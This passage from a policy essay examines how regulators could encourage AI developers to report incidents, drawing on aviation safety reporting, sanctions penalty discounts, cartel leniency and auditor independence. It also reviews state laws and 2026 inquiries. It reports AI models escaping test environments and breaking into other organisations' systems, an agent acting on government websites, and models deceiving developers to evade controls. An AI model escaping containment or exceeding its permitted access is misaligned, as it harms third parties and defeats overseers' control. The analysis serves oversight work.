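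The system received 1,464 reports and sent out 130 alerts about possible hazards in its first quarter, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* shows that it was receiving 8,841 reports a month by 2023. The narrower waiver didn't deter people from reporting, though some of the growth must come from heavier air traffic and new groups of users, such as drone operators. NASA credits the reports with helping to shape several safety rules, but admits that nobody can know how many accidents they prevented. The FAA warns that many incidents go unreported and that some people may report mainly to play down their own fault.

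This approach reduces the loss from reporting, often to almost nothing. In AI, it would suit near misses, such as an agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) that tried to leave its test environment and failed. Individual engineers could send these reports, as pilots do. But few companies build frontier models, so removing names might not hide which company a report is about. Kolt and colleagues, who propose anonymous reports to other developers and outside experts, accept that readers may recognise a company from the tests it describes.

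The system is also less useful for the most serious cases, because officials can't restrict a dangerous model without knowing which one it is. NASA passes reports about crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still on them, and a report that an agent broke into another company's computers might well fall under a similar exception.

### Half the fine

The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, takes the reports itself. Its *Economic Sanctions Enforcement Guidelines* (2009) cut the starting amount of a company's fine by at least half if the company voluntarily reports its own apparent violation. If officials first learn of the violation from another source and the company then cooperates substantially, the cut is generally 25% to 40%.

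Suppose a fine is $100m. A company that reports itself pays $50m, so on these figures alone it should report only if it thinks the chance of being caught is above 50%. But if it stays silent, gets caught and then cooperates, it pays $60m to $75m. Reporting then saves money on average only if the chance of being caught is above 67% (for a $75m fine) or 83% (for a $60m fine). Reducing fines for companies that cooperate late therefore weakens the incentive to report early. The advantage of reporting can be larger than in this example, because OFAC may close a case with no fine, and it considers self-disclosure when it decides.

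OFAC still offers the 50% cut, but there is little good evidence of its effect. OFAC expected about 125 disclosures a year when it wrote the guidelines. *Cuba, Iran, Sudan Top the List of OFAC Actions*, an article for sanctions specialists, looks at cases against four companies, only one of which had reported itself. It concludes that for years reporting did not necessarily save companies much.

The definition of "voluntary" matters as much as the size of the discount. A company gets no discount for a false or seriously incomplete report, or for answering a subpoena. It also gets none if an employee goes to officials without senior management's approval, which gives managers a reason to report before their staff do. Companies asked OFAC to reward any report made in good faith. OFAC refused because it couldn't tell good faith from bad, and instead asks whether it would have learned of the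 violation anyway.

Under that test, if a bank has to tell OFAC about a payment it blocked, the customer's own report doesn't count as voluntary, even if the customer reported first. An AI regulator that copied this rule could discourage developers from letting outsiders test their models, because a developer couldn't earn the discount for reporting a finding that the tester also had a duty to report. The regulator could avoid this by giving the developer credit for any finding that came from access the developer had granted.

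A discount for reporting also has no effect on a company that never looks for problems. The Commerce Department has warned exporters that they can't avoid the decision to disclose by choosing not to investigate, according to the National Law Review. When settling a case, the department considers how well the company's compliance programme finds problems. A similar rule for AI would give the full discount only to developers that had run the standard tests with reasonable effort.

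### The first to confess

Antitrust officials at the US Justice Department go further. When companies secretly agree to fix prices, the first to confess can escape criminal charges, and so can its employees who cooperate. To qualify, the company must stop taking part, help prosecute the others and compensate the victims. The second company to confess gets a lower fine at best.

The department made this leniency automatic in 1993 for companies that confess before an investigation begins. Applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. The economist Nathan Miller found in 2009 that officials discovered many more cartels right after the change, and later fewer than before it. That pattern would make sense if officials first caught more cartels and companies then formed fewer.

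Leniency removes the fine for one company, but it works mainly by raising the chance of detection for all the others. Suppose officials have a 15% chance of uncovering a cartel on their own, and the fine is $500m for each member. A member that stays silent then faces an expected fine of $75m. If it also thinks there is a 30% chance that another member will confess, its chance of getting caught rises to about 40%, and its expected fine to just over $200m.

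AI developers rarely share a secret in this way. If one company hides what its model can do, its rivals were not involved and have nothing to confess. The approach fits better when several developers have the same problem, such as a jailbreak that works on all their models. The first developer to report it could avoid a fine for having missed it, and officials would then test the other developers' models.

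A similar race can take place inside one company. Managers, safety staff and outside testers may all know about a hidden capability. If the company gets the discount only by reporting before any of them does, each extra person who knows makes silence riskier for the company. But this could lead managers to tell fewer people, so a regulator should ask who saw each test result.

### Who pays the auditor

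Independent testers directly raise the chance of detection. Charnock and colleagues mention that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic had invited him and could fix what he found.

An auditor whose income depends on the audited company has a reason to report fewer problems. In a study published in 2013, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a different arrangement with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had someone else repeat a sample of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely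 to wrongly report that a reading met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Measuring smoke is also much simpler than testing a frontier model. Still, a government could copy these changes for AI without knowing much about the models, although the repeat checks would require a second group of skilled testers.

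An auditor's independence can greatly reduce the fine a regulator needs. In the earlier example of self-reporting, a $600m fine was enough to make reporting worthwhile when officials had a 50% chance of discovering a hidden capability. If officials rely on an auditor that has a 50% chance of finding the capability but keeps quiet about half of what it finds, their chance drops to 25% and the fine has to rise to $2,200m.

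The auditors promised under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence will probably look more like the ordinary auditors in Gujarat. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the September 29 agreement as a set of voluntary commitments ("super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for all AI). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the accord provides for four layers of oversight, including internal audits, external audits and scrutiny by company boards, and that the White House was considering binding rules.

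Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the companies will hire the auditors themselves and face no penalty if they miss the year-end deadline. An auditor with full access could still find a great deal, but it would know that it might lose the next contract over a harsh report, and only six companies are offering such contracts.

Illinois will go further by requiring large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, this is the first such state law. Because the audits will be mandatory, developers will not be able to cancel them after a bad one, but they could still look for a more lenient auditor. The state could prevent this by assigning auditors, or by requiring developers to change them every few years and explain any early dismissal.

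### What the state laws require

The reporting rules in California and New York resemble each other, but New York's deadline is much shorter and California does more for whistleblowers.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
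| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Whistleblower protection | Covers staff who work on critical safety risks, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel | No section of its own, so staff rely on the state's general labour law |

A short reporting deadline brings officials in while they can still help, but it makes the first report more likely to be wrong. A regulator that wants quick reports has to forgive honest mistakes and let developers correct them later. OFAC similarly accepts a brief initial notice if the details follow within a reasonable time.

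A reporting deadline doesn't help until the developer knows about the incident. Anthropic learned in August of a January break-in by one of its models, so even under a 72-hour limit, the report would have come seven months after the incident.

California's definition is also narrow. It mostly covers deaths, injuries and large-scale catastrophes, along with models that make a catastrophe more likely by deceiving their developer to get around its controls. The three break-ins Anthropic disclosed in July caused no reported injuries, and the company blamed a configuration error, so SB 53 might not have required it to report any of them. A developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny could therefore have concealed similar incidents without breaking that law.

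Fines of this size hardly affect the calculation. In the same example, with no fine, a developer reports a capability only if officials have at least an 80% chance of discovering it. A $1 million fine lowers that threshold to 79.9%. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly sales, or $1.2 billion for a company that sells $40 billion a year, which would lower the threshold to about 36%. The state laws rely much more on whistleblowers, but SB 53 gives its special protection only to staff in certain jobs. This matters because an engineer outside the safety team may be the one who notices a model's new capability.

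SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, which protects a developer's reputation a little, but neither law gives a developer immunity for what it reports. In 2024, Kolt and colleagues proposed a *safe harbour*, a rule that would protect companies from legal liability arising from their reports, citing environmental and financial regulation as models. They also proposed penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, which auditors approved by the regulator would help to detect.

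Under one proposal for a voluntary system, developers would pay a deposit in advance and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith. A large enough deposit could act like a fine without any change in the law. Only developers that share safety information would receive it from others. This makes reporting more valuable as more companies join, but it offers least to a developer that is far ahead and has little to learn from its rivals.

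### The inquiries of autumn 2026

Developers can face inquiries after they disclose an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI said that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nine days later, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its own models. By the end of October, both companies faced inquiries in the United States and Europe.

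The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects US consumers, confirmed its investigation on September 30. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reports that the investigation began before OpenAI's disclosure. If so, it also began before Anthropic's, and neither disclosure caused it. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* says only that the FTC launched it during the summer. The agency declined to comment further, so its reasons for starting the investigation remain unknown.

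The disclosures probably affected what the FTC asked for. On October 14 it sent each company more than 50 pages of demands, covering documents on security incidents and safeguards as well as marketing and privacy (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). On October 26, the day Anthropic began pitching its shares to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives. Anthropic had just warned those investors to expect disproportionate scrutiny from the government (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

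In Europe, the link to the incidents is closer. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's digital chief, said in October that its AI Office had asked companies for information about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor use of their models. The quoted parts of her statement don't mention any particular incident. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report, says the requests concerned the summer's break-ins and that the office sent them because it considered the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

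By December 6 the Commission was assessing the replies and could open formal investigations that month, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. It is unclear whether the Commission can punish anyone for these incidents. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to the incidents. Some argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests.

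Enforcement in these cases may lead developers to disclose less. The two companies that described their break-ins are the only ones the FTC has confirmed sending subpoenas to, and a group of lawyers has sued OpenAI over Hugging Face. A third company with a similar incident that nobody knows about faces neither subpoenas nor lawsuits over it. A developer that sees this pattern will hesitate to report its next incident, whether or not officials meant to punish candour.

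The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has added to the suspicion by saying that AI companies were trying to panic Americans into supporting rules that would keep out smaller competitors. If he regards companies' warnings as lobbying, he is unlikely to reward a company for making them.

The inquiry can also be read as ordinary accountability. The models broke into other people's computers, and those people have a right to an explanation and perhaps compensation. A driver who reports hitting a parked car still has to pay for the damage. Hugging Face might also have traced the attack without OpenAI's help, in which case OpenAI would have faced the same inquiry later and looked worse for staying silent.

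The second reading fits the evidence better so far. If Walker's account is right, the FTC would have investigated even if both companies had said nothing in July. The AI Office complained that they had disclosed too little. A company can avoid that complaint by disclosing everything, but also by disclosing nothing, because the AI Office can only ask about incidents it has heard of. The FTC says it will send demands to other organisations. If these include developers that never disclosed an incident, the first reading will look much weaker.

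Officials have since required developers to report incidents, but in a way that may discourage reporting. In October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. The president's Super Intelligence Force called this use of government systems "fraudulent" and told the whole industry to report and fix incidents immediately. Ferguson co-chairs that body, so a developer that obeys is reporting to the head of the agency that may take it to court. The FAA solved this problem 50 years ago by handing its reports to NASA.

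### What the protection should cover

If a safe harbour removed every consequence, a careless developer could let the same agent escape every month and avoid punishment by reporting it each time. The FAA avoids this problem in aviation by waiving punishment only for accidental violations by people with a clean record over the past five years. An AI regulator could similarly withdraw the waiver from a developer that reports the same failure twice without having tried to fix it.

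Developers could also hide a serious incident among thousands of trivial ones. Walker mentions that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of potential incidents in September. If officials received 30,000 raw reports and spent an hour on each, the work would take about 15 people a year. NASA handles large numbers because its analysts sort the reports quickly. In February 2026, it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts. An AI regulator could require developers to rank their own incidents by severity and fine them for deliberately ranking one too low.

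The most important limit on protection for reporting is that it should not stop officials from restricting a dangerous model. Suppose a developer reports that its model can break into hospital networks. Officials should not use the report to fine the developer for an honest mistake, or treat it worse than a company whose identical model they discovered themselves. But the report by itself does not make the hospitals any safer, so officials must still be able to restrict the model. If reporting prevented a restriction, the developers with the most dangerous models would gain the most from reporting, and the public would get no protection from it.

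OpenAI announced in September that it would halt the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did poorly in safety tests. Under a good rule, OpenAI would suffer no disadvantage from this announcement beyond the delay itself. Its honesty about the results would not entitle it to release the model.

The delay is still a loss, and a developer can avoid it by hiding the results, so protecting developers that report can't remove the whole incentive to stay silent. Audits and protected whistleblowers have to counter the rest. Suppose they raise the chance of discovery to 60% in the earlier example. Even with no fine, a developer is then better off reporting if the restriction on those that report causes a 20% smaller loss, for instance by lasting 24 days instead of 30.

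When a developer reports a problem with its model, officials can often shorten the restriction without leaving anyone in more danger. The developer can hand over its test records on the first day, so officials need less time to confirm the problem and check the repair. The reduction should depend on how much time this saves. If the repair fails its test, the model should stay restricted, however honest its developer has been.
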